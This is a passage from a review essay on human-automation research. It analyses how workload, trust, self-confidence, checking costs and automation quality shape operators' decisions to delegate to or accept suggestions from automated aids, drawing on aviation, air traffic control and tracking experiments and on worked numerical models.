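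### Four flight tasks and a panel of switches

Ranes and colleagues tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes the tasks in a companion experiment. The aviator uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, pumps fuel to keep two draining tanks near a set level, answers radio calls to one callsign, and presses a button within 5 seconds when a light comes on.

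In the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, aviators could automate any task at any time or wait for a prompt. They switched automation on without a prompt much more often for some tasks than for others. Each task has 68 observations, one per aviator per trial.

| Task | Trials with unprompted switching on |
|---|---|
| Managing fuel | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
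| Monitoring lights | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Ranes and colleagues point out that fuel management and tracking need continuous attention. An aviator who automates tracking no longer has to keep steering the circle, whereas automating the lights saves only an occasional button press. The aviators may therefore have handed over the tasks that took up most of their time. But this evidence compares tasks within the same trial, and does not show that the aviators would hand over more if all four tasks became harder.

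### Higher workload where aviators followed prompts

Aviators rated their workload on a sliding scale several times per trial. The ratings averaged 20.78 when they followed prompts and 15.85 when they did not. Both averages look low on the researchers' workload axis, which runs to 80. The finding may therefore be about aviators who were slightly busier than usual and may not apply to those close to overload.

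The link was significant in the main analysis (p < 0.001). It was weaker (p = 0.036) in a Firth regression, which is more reliable when one of two outcomes is rare. Ranes and colleagues ran this check where outcomes varied little, so the aviators probably followed either most of the prompts or few of them. They do not report how many prompts appeared or what share the aviators followed.

Without those numbers, the link could arise simply because struggling aviators receive more prompts. Suppose an aviator follows 30% of prompts however busy the trial is. If the researchers scored compliance as they scored delegation, once per task in each trial, the chance of recording it would be

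no prompts: 0%

one prompt: 30%

four prompts: 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Differences between aviators could also contribute, since some may give high ratings whatever they are doing and also tend to follow prompts. The researchers could check for this by comparing each rating with that aviator's average.

### Missing a prompt

People also have to notice a prompt before they can follow it. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021), 20 military officers and civilian staff directed trucks to put out a forest fire in a game called C3Fire. They typed requests to what they thought was an automated agent but was actually a researcher in another room following a script.

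A second fire broke out during each ten-minute scenario, and the agent reported it in the chat window without a sound alert. Only four of the first ten participants noticed it. Those who missed it reported much lower workload near the end of the scenario because they thought their work was almost done. A researcher in the room pointed the other ten participants to the message if they had not seen it by the fifth minute.

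The participants who missed the message had low workload because they missed it, but the data would have looked much the same if low workload had made them miss it. Awareness of a problem could similarly have raised both the aviators' workload ratings and their chance of following the prompt. An aviator who notices that the fuel tanks are running low may feel busier and also see why the prompt makes sense, while one who has not noticed may feel fine and ignore it.

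### Prompts triggered by workload

Vogl and colleagues based prompts on estimated workload rather than poor performance. They used IMPRINT, the program behind Goodman's simulated player, to estimate the workload of 192 combinations of task states. When the estimate for the current combination passed an upper limit, the software chose the task whose automation should reduce workload the most. In the voluntary condition, the switch for that task turned red, and the aviator decided whether to use it. In the forced condition, the software turned the automation on. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software suggested or imposed a return to manual control.

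This arrangement separates prompts from the pilot's own mistakes. But like the planning aid for air traffic controllers that came on only in heavy traffic, it never suggests automation at low load, so responses at low and high load can't be compared. To compare them, researchers would have to show some prompts at random moments.

Vogl and colleagues asked whether 24 aviators did better with voluntary or forced handovers. The averages below come from the conditions in which the software did not show its reasoning.

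| | Voluntary | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index, out of 100) | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Communications score | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Score on questions about understanding the situation | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Deciding about each suggestion added little to rated workload. People who made these decisions showed significantly better understanding across the experiment, although some of this advantage may come from the questions used to measure it. One question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who make that decision themselves are more likely to remember it.

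### No reported effect on unprompted switching

Ranes and colleagues conclude that compliance depended on workload and delegation on the type of task. They report no estimate of how workload affected delegation, so the effect may be zero, or it may be as large as the effect on compliance but estimated too imprecisely to detect. A direct test would analyse both behaviours together to determine whether workload affected one more than the other.

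The load that the researchers programmed into the trials did not predict use of automation either. They compared two sequences of difficulty, 3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9, which they describe as easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. Both sequences in fact go up and down. If each stage lasted equally long, the average difficulty was

(3 + 9 + 6 + 9 + 3) ÷ 5 = 6.0

(9 + 3 + 9 + 6 + 9) ÷ 5 = 7.2

The study therefore compared two orders with fairly similar averages, so aviators could have automated far more tasks at level 9 than at level 3 and still used automation for about the same share of both trials.

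The software recorded when aviators used the switches, so the same data could support a better test. If each stage lasted a minute and every task started under manual control, the first minute would be the most useful, because the difficulty was 3 in one order and 9 in the other and the aviators would not yet have automated anything. Later minutes are harder to compare, because an aviator who has already automated tracking cannot switch it on again when the difficulty rises.

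Earlier research also gives little support for a simple effect of load. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley note that operators name high workload as a reason to use automation, but that making a task harder or easier in the laboratory often does not change how much people use the automation. They conclude that workload, trust and risk can all influence use, but that large differences between people make use hard to predict.

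Aviators who were generally more trusting of automation also reported more trust in this system, but neither measure was related to how much they used it. With only 17 people, a correlation between general trust and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Parasuraman and Riley also describe two studies that found no relationship between attitudes to automation and reliance on it.

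The aviators did not use the 90% reliable automation significantly more than the 70% reliable version. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough to someone with four tasks to do. McFadden and colleagues, however, found that people used an automatic tracker more as it became more reliable.

### The effort of handing work over

If load did affect the two behaviours differently, the reason would not have to be that people trust prompts more when busy. A pilot who switches automation on unprompted has to realise that help would be useful, decide which task to hand over and find time to do it. Parasuraman and Riley call this effort cognitive overhead, and observe that it can discourage people from using an aid that would benefit them. A prompt reduces the effort by indicating which task to hand over and when. Higher load makes help more valuable but also harder to arrange,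 so a prompt could make more difference when someone is busy.

The firefighting game offers some evidence that people hand over more when doing so takes less effort. Each participant played three scenarios. A single typed message could ask the agent to refill only one truck in the first scenario, up to two in the second, and up to three in the last. From the first scenario to the last, the median number of tasks that participants handed over rose from 14 to 20.5, while the median number of messages barely changed, from 14 to 15.

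The rise is partly a result of the rules, since participants could hand over only one task per message in the first scenario. Practice may also have contributed to it, because everyone played the scenarios in the same order. There was no significant increase from the second scenario to the third, although participants could include another truck in each message in the third.

In the last scenario, the agent also asked permission to refill more trucks, and the participant only had to type "y" to approve. Brown and colleagues' count of tasks handed over appears to include these approvals, so it combines delegation with acceptance. Counting the two separately would have shown whether participants sent fewer requests of their own once the agent began to ask.

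Brown and colleagues varied what the automation could do and did not compare light with heavy taskload. Although they describe task difficulty as rising along with automation, they used the same layout of trucks and fires in every scenario and only rotated the map.

### How long automation stayed on

Among the aviators, the time automation was switched on was more strongly related to delegation (estimate 0.309) than to compliance (0.193). Ranes and colleagues express this time as a share of the trial, so the estimates correspond to about 93 and 58 seconds out of five minutes.

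They infer that people keep automation on longer when they have chosen it themselves. The difference between the estimates is less certain than that conclusion implies. Treating the two as independent, its standard error is

√(0.041² + 0.052²) ≈ 0.066

The difference of 0.116 is about 1.75 times as large, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.08.

Timing could also explain the difference. An aviator can automate a task at the start of a trial, but a prompt comes only after performance has dropped. Suppose that in a 300-second trial, one aviator switches automation on after 30 seconds, another follows a prompt after 150 seconds, and neither switches it off. Automation then runs for 90% of the trial for the first aviator and 50% for the second, though both were equally willing to leave it on. A fairer comparison would measure how long automation stayed on after each switch as a share of the time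 remaining.

Task scores were 1.06 points higher for each additional 10% of the time that automation was on. Workload ratings, however, had almost no relationship with the amount of automation (p = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues think the aviators still had to monitor the automated tasks.

But automation could lower workload and still appear unrelated to it if people use it mainly when they are busy. Suppose automation takes 20 points off a workload rating, and an aviator switches it on when the rating would otherwise be 60 and leaves it off when the rating is 40. The rating is then 40 in both cases, so automation seems to have no effect.

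Requiring people to use automation at some times and work manually at others avoids this problem. *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* (Harris, Hancock and colleagues, 1995) used a similar set of tasks, including tracking, which could be automated. (This is a different Harris from the one who studied timing in Space Navigator.) When tracking was automatic, participants reported lower workload, managed resources better, and monitored more accurately but more slowly.

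When these participants could choose, those with seven hours of training switched between manual and automatic tracking, and they performed better than when they had only one or the other. They may have handed tracking over at busy moments and taken it back at quiet ones, but the performance gain does not prove this, because they could also have switched when they got tired or bored.

The amount of training may matter. The aviators' whole session, including questionnaires and practice, lasted 90 to 120 minutes. People new to a system may settle on a few tasks to automate and only later learn to adjust as the load changes.

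### Handing over moving targets

A simpler task lets researchers compare how much people hand over with how much they should. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) showed participants 19 circles and marked six as targets. The marks then disappeared and all the circles moved for 11 seconds. Participants decided beforehand how many targets to track. They gained a point for each target they identified correctly at the end and lost a point for each wrong choice.

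Participants did 25 trials alone, then 50 with a computer that tracked every target they had not chosen. The computer never made a mistake. The researchers told one group of 26 nothing about its accuracy and told another group of 26 that it was flawless.

| Average per trial | Not told the computer's accuracy | Told it was flawless |
|---|---|---|
| Targets tracked when working alone | 3.42 | 3.35 |
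| Targets kept when working with the computer | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| Targets left to the computer | 3.32 | 3.81 |

The computer took more than half of the targets, but participants had not tracked most of these when working alone. The uninformed group tracked 0.74 fewer targets with the computer than alone (3.42 − 2.68), and the informed group tracked 1.16 fewer. As in Space Navigator, where the agent drew most first routes, the automation's share of the work overstates how much people chose to give up.

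Because the computer was perfect, the best split was to leave it all six targets and score 6 points. Participants came close to that without doing so. The uninformed group was right about 97% of the time on the targets they kept, which gives an approximate score of

2.68 × (0.97 − 0.03) + 3.32 ≈ 5.84 points

The same calculation gives 5.87 points for the informed group. Participants working alone scored only about 3 points, so the computer helped a lot, but giving it the last two or three targets would have added less than 0.2 points. Participants had little to gain by handing those over, since they received the same payment whatever they scored and would have had nothing to do for 11 seconds.

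Every trial had six targets, so the experiment does not show whether people hand over more as the number rises. The share they hand over could rise even if their preferences stayed the same, because someone who always keeps 2.68 targets leaves the computer 55% of six targets and 67% of eight. Researchers who varied the number of targets would therefore need to report the number kept as well as the share handed over.

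### Having something else to do

Wahn and colleagues wondered whether participants had kept some targets to avoid boredom, or because they felt they ought to do the task the researchers had given them. Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, tested this by letting participants who handed over all six targets spend the trial on another task, a paper puzzle that involved mentally rotating shapes. Each of the three experiments had 26 participants.

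| What participants knew about the computer | Payment for each correct puzzle | Trials in which they handed over all six targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 10 cents | 51% |
| That it was flawless | 10 cents | 82% |
| That it was flawless | None | 57% |

In the earlier experiments, participants always kept some of the targets. With the puzzle available, they handed the whole task to the computer in more than half of the trials, even when the puzzle earned them no extra money. Many said they wanted to avoid boredom. In the two experiments with payment, participants would lose 5 euros if overall tracking accuracy fell below 90%, which gave those who did not know the computer's accuracy a good reason to keep tracking.

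Opinions of the computer also seemed to matter more than they had for the aviators. Wahn and Schmitz combined data from 104 people in the earlier experiments and their first two new ones. People who rated the computer as more reliable and competent handed over more targets, but a general desire for control did not predict how many they handed over. Participants rated the computer afterwards, so handing over more targets may have improved their opinion of it.

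Participants could do the puzzle only if they gave up tracking entirely, so they swapped one demanding task for another rather than simply adding to their load. A pilot who automates tracking, by contrast, still has to deal with fuel, radio calls and lights. If people keep work partly to stay occupied, they may delegate more readily when other work is waiting, even if they could manage everything themselves. Making a single task harder would not have the same effect, which could be one reason why changes in difficulty often don't change how much people use automation.

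## Why might acceptance rise with taskload and then fall?

Delegation can rise and then fall with taskload if one influence makes automation more attractive as objects accumulate and another makes it less attractive once there are many. The four main candidates are a shortage of time, the effort of engaging and checking the automation, the balance between operators' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and a decline in the automation's performance as objects crowd together. On their own, these influences would produce different patterns of delegation.

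| Explanation | Few objects | Moderate number | Many objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited time | Little delegation | More | Most |
| Cost of engaging and checking | Little, because help isn't worth the effort | More | Most if operators can leave the automation on, less if every action needs attention |
| Trust against self-confidence | Little, because operators feel capable | More, as self-confidence drops | Stays high unless trust drops too |
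| Automation that copes badly with crowding | Most | Less | Least |

No explanation in the table accounts for both a rise and a fall without a further assumption. If the ship-count curve in Space Navigator is real, it probably has more than one cause.

### Running out of time

The relief-centre operator who needed 3 seconds per drone had to leave at least a third of the drones to the software when one arrived every 2 seconds. If one arrived every second, the share would be at least two-thirds. If delegating takes no time, delegation keeps rising as drones arrive faster, because the operator has less time for each one.

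Under management by consent, a shortage of time can instead lower acceptance, because operators leave more proposals unanswered. But players in Space Navigator delegated a ship by leaving it alone, which is easier when the screen is busy.

### When help takes too long to arrange

Handing work over can also take time. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991; journal version 1993) analyses a simulation in which five people, each working alone, flew a scout helicopter and typed commands for four other helicopters. An autopilot could fly the scout, but only at 75% of its top manual speed and with higher fuel use. The designers expected people to switch the autopilot on before typing and take back control afterwards.

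Nobody switched the autopilot on specifically to cover typing. Two people used it almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth for reasons unrelated to typing. Setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds and typing a command took 5 to 15, so setting it could take as long as the typing it was supposed to cover.

Kirlik calculated when the autopilot was worth using. In the calculation, the autopilot earns 1 point per second. A pilot who flies 40% better earns 1.4 points per second by hand but nothing while typing. If typing takes 10 seconds and the gap between typing sessions is 40 seconds, flying by hand throughout earns

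1.4 × 40 ÷ 50 = 1.12 points per second

Switching to the autopilot for each typing session raises this to about 1.3 if setup takes 1 second. If setup takes more than 7 seconds, the pilot does better never to use the autopilot. When delays in typing are very harmful, switching is worthwhile only if setup takes a second or less. Otherwise, the pilot does better to use either manual control or the autopilot all the time.

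Kirlik kept the gap at 40 seconds, but suggests that frequent interruptions could make constant automation the better choice. The same arithmetic supports this. With a gap of 20 seconds, flying by hand earns

1.4 × 20 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.93 points per second

which is less than the autopilot's 1 point. As typing becomes more frequent, this pilot should go from never using the autopilot to always using it, and no fall follows at higher loads.

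The effort of using automated help could make acceptance fall at high taskload only if operators had to repeat that effort for each object. An operator who must set up or check every automated action has the least time to do so when the screen is full. Players in Space Navigator had nothing to set up, so setup cannot explain the fall in acceptance there, but checking the agent's routes might.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

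Operators may also use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Lee and Moray's 1994 study found that people running a simulated plant tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers.

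Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this idea into a formal model. Trust moves gradually towards what the operator believes the automation can do, and self-confidence moves towards what they believe they can do by hand. The operator's preference for automation is the difference:

preference = trust − self-confidence

At each step, it changes according to

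new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × (A − M) + noise

where A is the believed capability of the automation, M is the believed capability of manual control, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly opinions change. The operator switches to automation when the preference rises above a threshold, θ, and returns to manual control only when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, they carry on as they are.

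Gao and Lee used s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 for a simulated orange juice plant. Consider an operator who is working by hand with a preference of −0.4. The load rises, and they now believe that the automation is better by 0.4. Ignoring noise, their preference goes from −0.4 to

0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0

and then to 0.2 and 0.3, so they switch at the third step. If the load then eases and A − M returns to −0.4, they take another three steps to switch back. If the automation had seemed better by only 0.2, the preference would never have passed 0.27, and they would have kept working by hand.

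Two operators with the same number of objects may therefore behave differently if one has just had a quiet spell and the other a busy one. In an experiment that raises the load and then lowers it, changes in delegation should lag behind both the rise and the fall.

The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how 24 people used automation as faults came and went. However, Gao and Lee chose some of its parameters by searching for a good fit, which they caution is not a sufficient test. The model has no term for taskload. Load could change A, M or θ. According to the underlying theory, θ should shrink when people have less time to decide, but Gao and Lee held it constant. A smaller θ would make busy operators switch sooner both to and from automation, so it would not by itself make them use automation more.

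### Does self-confidence fall as objects are added?

The model predicts that delegation will rise if load lowers people's confidence in themselves more than their trust in the automation. In *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) suggest that this might happen because people tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. Difficulty should therefore make them more willing to hand a task over. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) similarly links perceived difficulty to delegation through people's views of their own ability and the AI's.

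The proposal works only if people judge automation much as they judge other people. On a hard task, people can overestimate their own score and still believe they do worse than others. Someone who gets 25% of answers right might believe that they get 40% right and that others get 50%. An aid that gets 35% right would help them. They will reject it if they compare its 35% with the 40% they believe they get, but accept it if they assume it is about as good as the average person.

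Li and colleagues also consider reducing overreliance with cognitive aids that make a task seem easier. If self-confidence drives delegation, such an aid should make people delegate less even when the number of objects stays the same. The self-confidence explanation doesn't account for why acceptance would fall at high load, because more objects on the screen should only make people feel less capable and so delegate more.

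Patton (2023) provides more direct evidence in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a dissertation that varied the number of objects. In the third experiment, 86 people tried to identify a single hostile ship from its movements. In some trials, they could switch on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
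| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

Use of the aid rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and then levelled off, as did the difference between trust and self-confidence. Among people who chose whether to use the aid with both 2 and 15 ships, average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, while trust barely changed (3.20 and 3.21). A shortage of time probably doesn't explain the rise in use, because the other ships moved only when the participant did.

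Self-confidence was not the whole explanation either, because the number of ships still predicted use of the aid after Patton accounted for self-confidence (p = 0.004). Across individuals, the difference between trust and self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variation in use. Lee's much higher percentages come from a model that also included each operator's general bias and, according to Gao and Lee, their previous use of automation. Previous use predicts current use well when people rarely switch.

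In Patton's first experiment, load rose without a significant change in self-confidence. About 150 students dispatched trucks, with optional automated alerts, while matching package codes. Harder codes lowered their scores on both tasks but did not significantly change their confidence in dispatching trucks or their use of the alerts. However, their workload ratings rose only from 3.33 to 3.55 on a five-point scale, so this is weak evidence against an effect of load itself.

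### Automation that gets worse as the screen fills

The Space Navigator agent's straight routes became more dangerous as the screen filled. But a decline in quality does not always make people use automation less. In Patton's second experiment, a similar aid highlighted the hostile ship in 89% of trials with 5 ships and 62% with 20. Use of the aid rose from 52% to 63%. (This comparison was significant, although the test across all four ship counts was not.)

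The participants' accuracy, averaged over trials with and without the aid, also fell, from 46% to 24%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because participants had to identify the ship's behaviour as well as the ship, but the aid probably kept most of its advantage. Participants could also ignore a highlight they thought was wrong, so switching the aid on had little downside. In Space Navigator, by contrast, a bad route takes effect unless the player replaces it.

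Zhang and Deniz (2024), cited in *How does AI reshape worker quality in the AI Age?* (Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), found that workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even though the AI was less accurate on them. This is consistent with Patton's result. A fall in delegation should therefore depend on whether the automation's performance declines faster than the operator's and whether the operator notices.

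People may be slow to notice when an aid's reliability changes. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed reliability judgements by 240 students who classified vessels with an aid whose reliability could change without warning. The judgements moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, although the aid's latest answers strongly influenced them.

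One of the learning rules that Strickland and colleagues tested moves the judgement by a fixed fraction of the gap between what the person expected and what happened. With an invented fraction of one-tenth, someone who has learned that an aid is 90% reliable will still, on average, judge it to be

50% + 40% × 0.9⁵ ≈ 74%

reliable five answers after its true reliability drops to 50%. A brief spell of crowding could be over before they had adjusted. Players of Space Navigator didn't have to learn this way, because they could see a straight line heading towards another ship. Crowding should reduce delegation soonest when the operator can see the trouble coming.

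### A worked example

These influences could together make acceptance rise and then fall, as an invented model illustrates. In the model, an operator has n objects on screen and can leave the next action to automation.

- Delegating saves 2 seconds. Each second is worth 2n points, because more objects compete for the operator's attention, so the saving is worth 4n points.
- The automation may act badly, with an expected loss of 0.2n² points.
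- Giving up direct control costs 15 points, however many objects are present. This cost is higher for operators with more confidence in themselves.

The net gain from delegating is

4n − 0.2n² − 15

| Objects | Value of time saved | Expected loss from a poor action | Cost of giving up control | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 15 | −7.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
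| 15 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 15 | −15 |

Delegating is worthwhile between 5 and 15 objects, and most worthwhile at 10. With fewer than 5, the time saved doesn't make up for losing control, and with more than 15, the automation's mistakes do too much harm.

The loss can grow with n² because objects interact in pairs. The number of pairs on a screen is n(n − 1) ÷ 2, which grows roughly with n². But a single new route adds only one pair for each object already there, so the expected number of conflicts it causes grows with n, not n². For the loss from one action to grow with n², each conflict must also cost more on a crowded screen. If a new route has a 5% chance of conflicting with each object, and the operator needs 2 seconds to sort out each conflict, the expected loss is

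0.05n conflicts × 2 seconds × 2n points per second = 0.2n² points

(For simplicity, this counts n other objects instead of n − 1.) If the penalty for every conflict were a fixed 40 points instead, the loss would be 2n points and the net gain would be 2n − 15, which keeps rising as n grows. Delegation eventually falls only if the loss grows faster than the value of the time saved.

A perfectly consistent operator would delegate everything when there are between 5 and 15 objects and nothing outside that range. Across a group, acceptance can rise and fall more gradually because operators differ. Suppose that a third of operators count giving up control as a loss of 5 points, another third as a loss of 15 and the rest as a loss of 25. Then one-third would delegate with 3 objects, two-thirds with 10, one-third with 17 and none with 20.

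### Changing one assumption at a time

Small changes to the model can move the curve, remove one side of it or eliminate delegation altogether.

| Assumption changed | Net gain | When delegating pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4n − 0.2n² − 15 | Between 5 and 15 objects |
| The automation handles crowding well, so the loss stays at 5 points | 4n − 20 | Above 5 objects, with no upper limit |
| Checking each action takes 0.2 seconds | 3.6n − 0.2n² − 15 | From 7 to 11 objects |
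| Checking each action takes 0.5 seconds | 3n − 0.2n² − 15 | Never |
| A second is always worth 20 points | 25 − 2n | Up to 12 objects, and most with the fewest |

Acceptance doesn't fall at high taskload if the automation handles crowding well, and it doesn't rise in the first place if time is no more valuable on a busy screen than on a quiet one. Checking the automation's work narrows the range of taskloads at which delegation is worthwhile from both ends, and half a second of checking makes delegation a bad choice at every taskload.

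These rows assume that checking takes time but finds no errors. If half a second of checking also halves the expected loss, the net gain becomes 3n − 0.1n² − 15, and delegating is worthwhile from 7 to 23 objects. This range starts at a higher load than in the original model and extends to much higher loads.

Checking may also take longer when there are more objects to compare. Imagine automation that never makes a mistake, but whose actions the operator checks for 0.1 seconds per object on screen. Delegating now saves 2 − 0.1n seconds, so the net gain is

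2n × (2 − 0.1n) − 15 = 4n − 0.2n² − 15

Automation that makes more mistakes in crowded conditions can produce exactly the same curve as flawless automation that takes longer to check, so we could not tell from even a perfectly measured curve which one operators were responding to.

### Telling the explanations apart

To test whether operators delegate because they lack time, researchers could vary how fast objects arrive while keeping the average number on screen constant. For example, the screen holds ten ships on average whether they arrive every 2 seconds and stay for 20 seconds or arrive every 4 seconds and stay for 40. The researchers would measure how much of the operator's time the work took up. If operators delegate because they lack time, they should delegate more when ships arrive every 2 seconds.

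To measure how much time automation takes to use, a study would need to record how long operators spend setting it up and inspecting what it does. Clicks would show the setup time, and eye tracking would roughly measure the inspection time. If inspections get longer as objects are added, and operators delegate more again when a clearer display shortens inspections, then inspection time is a likely cause of the fall in acceptance.

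Researchers need ratings of trust and self-confidence at each load, preferably before the operator decides. Patton collected them afterwards, when people may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just done. A stronger test would change self-confidence without changing the load, but this can be difficult. Patton tried to make a 15-ship task seem harder or easier by first showing people either 2 or 28 ships, but both groups rated the 15-ship task about equally difficult.

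To measure the automation's quality, researchers could calculate what it would have done with every object, including those the operator handled. Scoring only the actions it took would be misleading, because operators may keep the most dangerous cases for themselves. The researchers could then replace the Space Navigator agent with one that steers around other ships but is otherwise the same. If players still took back first routes on crowded screens, bad routes could not be the main reason. If they stopped, trust ratings from games with the original agent would help show whether players had lost confidence in that agent generally or had seen that particular routes would end in collisions.

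## Do busy operators accept more wrong suggestions?

People seem to catch fewer of the automation's mistakes when they feel busier than usual. For each point their workload rating rose above their own average, participants in one air traffic control simulation were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed. It is less clear whether busy people also approve more wrong suggestions, because several experiments that included wrong suggestions kept the load constant.

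Higher acceptance in heavy traffic, as at Shannon, is not enough to show that busy operators accept more wrong suggestions, and neither is the link that Ranes and colleagues found between workload and following prompts.

### More right advice, more wrong advice or both

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 suggestions, 900 right and 100 wrong. The invented counts below show three ways total acceptance could rise when the operator gets busy.

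| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Total acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 720 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 74% |
| Busy, accepts more right advice | 810 (90%) | 20 (20%) | 83% |
| Busy, accepts more wrong advice | 720 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 78% |
| Busy, accepts more of both | 810 (90%) | 34 (34%) | 84% |

In the third row, misuse triples, but total acceptance rises by only 4 percentage points because wrong suggestions are rare. Changes in misuse are harder to detect from total acceptance when the aid is more reliable.

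The operator in the last row accepts more wrong advice without having become worse at recognising it. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The usual measure of how well they tell them apart is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The result is about 1.7 in both the first and last rows, so this operator has only become readier to say yes. In the third row it drops to about 0.6.

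Accepting suggestions more readily can reduce the total number of mistakes. The quiet operator rejects 180 right suggestions and accepts 20 wrong ones, which makes 200 mistakes. The operator in the last row rejects 90 right suggestions and accepts 34 wrong ones, which makes 124. But if accepting a wrong suggestion does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the operator in the last row does more harm, 430 units against 380.

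### Checking less when attention is needed elsewhere

Researchers call it complacency when an operator checks automation less than its reliability warrants. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) draws on a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh that linked complacency to dividing attention among several tasks. An overloaded operator concentrates on one task and leaves another to automation that isn't reliable enough to go unwatched. Operators are more likely to do this if they are inexperienced or if the automation has been correct for a long time.

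The word suggests laziness, but checking less can be sensible. Gegoff and colleagues describe models in which people look at information when it is worth more than the effort of looking. Suppose that accepting a wrong suggestion costs 100 points and that a 5-second check catches every error. If the aid is 90% reliable, each check saves an average of

0.10 × 100 = 10 points

Checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds. When the operator has little to do, each second spent checking loses 1 point, so the check loses 5 points in total and is worth making. Each second loses 3 points when the operator is busy, and the total of 15 is more than the check saves. If the aid is only 65% reliable, a check saves 35 points and is worth making in both cases.

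On these assumptions, taskload would be a moderator. A higher taskload would increase misuse of the better aid and leave misuse of the worse one unchanged.

### Conflicts that the automation missed

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic in three 30-minute sessions. The sector held a median of eight aircraft. The automation dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to find and resolve the six it missed.

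For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts on its own by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether the two aircraft would come too close.

The simulation paused every three minutes so that students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each missed conflict, the researchers averaged the student's last two workload ratings and subtracted the student's overall average, which removes the effect of habitually high ratings.

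The figure of 1.75 comes from a logistic regression, so it should apply to odds, not to percentages. Suppose a student normally resolves 80% of the conflicts that the automation misses, which is odds of 4 to 1. When the student's workload rating is one point above average, the odds become

4 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.3 to 1

or about 70%. At two points above average, the chance is about 57%.

The factor was 2.02 for students whose automation highlighted conflicts and 1.51 for those whose automation resolved them. This difference may be due to chance, since allowing for it did not improve the model's predictions. However, the students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12 seconds longer on average to deal with the ones it missed.

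Griffiths and colleagues measured workload but did not vary it, so something else, such as fatigue, could have caused both the high workload ratings and the missed conflicts. Each extra point of fatigue lowered the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.40, and students tended to feel tired and busy at the same times. They analysed the two ratings in separate models, so part of the apparent effect of workload may be due to fatigue.

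Busy students might also have missed more conflicts without automation. They had automation in all three sessions, so the experiment can't separate greater reliance on it from a general decline in their ability to find conflicts. The trust ratings offer little evidence of greater reliance. When students trusted the automation more than usual, the odds that they resolved a conflict it had missed rose by a factor of 1.36. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have come from a better sense of when the automation would fail.

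The same team found no effect of workload in an earlier experiment, in which 102 students used the automation that resolved conflicts itself. Students in the 2025 experiment reported higher workload, which may have made an effect easier to detect. The conflicting results are a reason for caution about the exact figure of 1.75.

Failing to notice a conflict is also different from approving a bad suggestion, as with the mistaken strikes under management by exception.

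### Following a wrong highlight

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) recorded what people did when an aid pointed to the wrong answer. In a task similar to the one in Patton's dissertation, each of 126 participants moved a ship around the screen and tried to identify which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile.

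The aid was right 87% of the time. Participants chose the highlighted ship in 87% of all trials and in 71% of the trials where the aid was wrong. Patton and colleagues point out that 71% is lower than the aid's reliability, and conclude that participants weren't always following it blindly. It is more useful to compare the 71% with how often participants followed the aid when it was right. If that share is x, then

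0.87x + 0.13 × 0.71 = 0.87

which makes x about 89%. The table applies these percentages to 100 trials.

| | Followed the aid | Overrode the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (87 trials) | 78 | 9 |
| Aid wrong (13 trials) | 9 | 4 |

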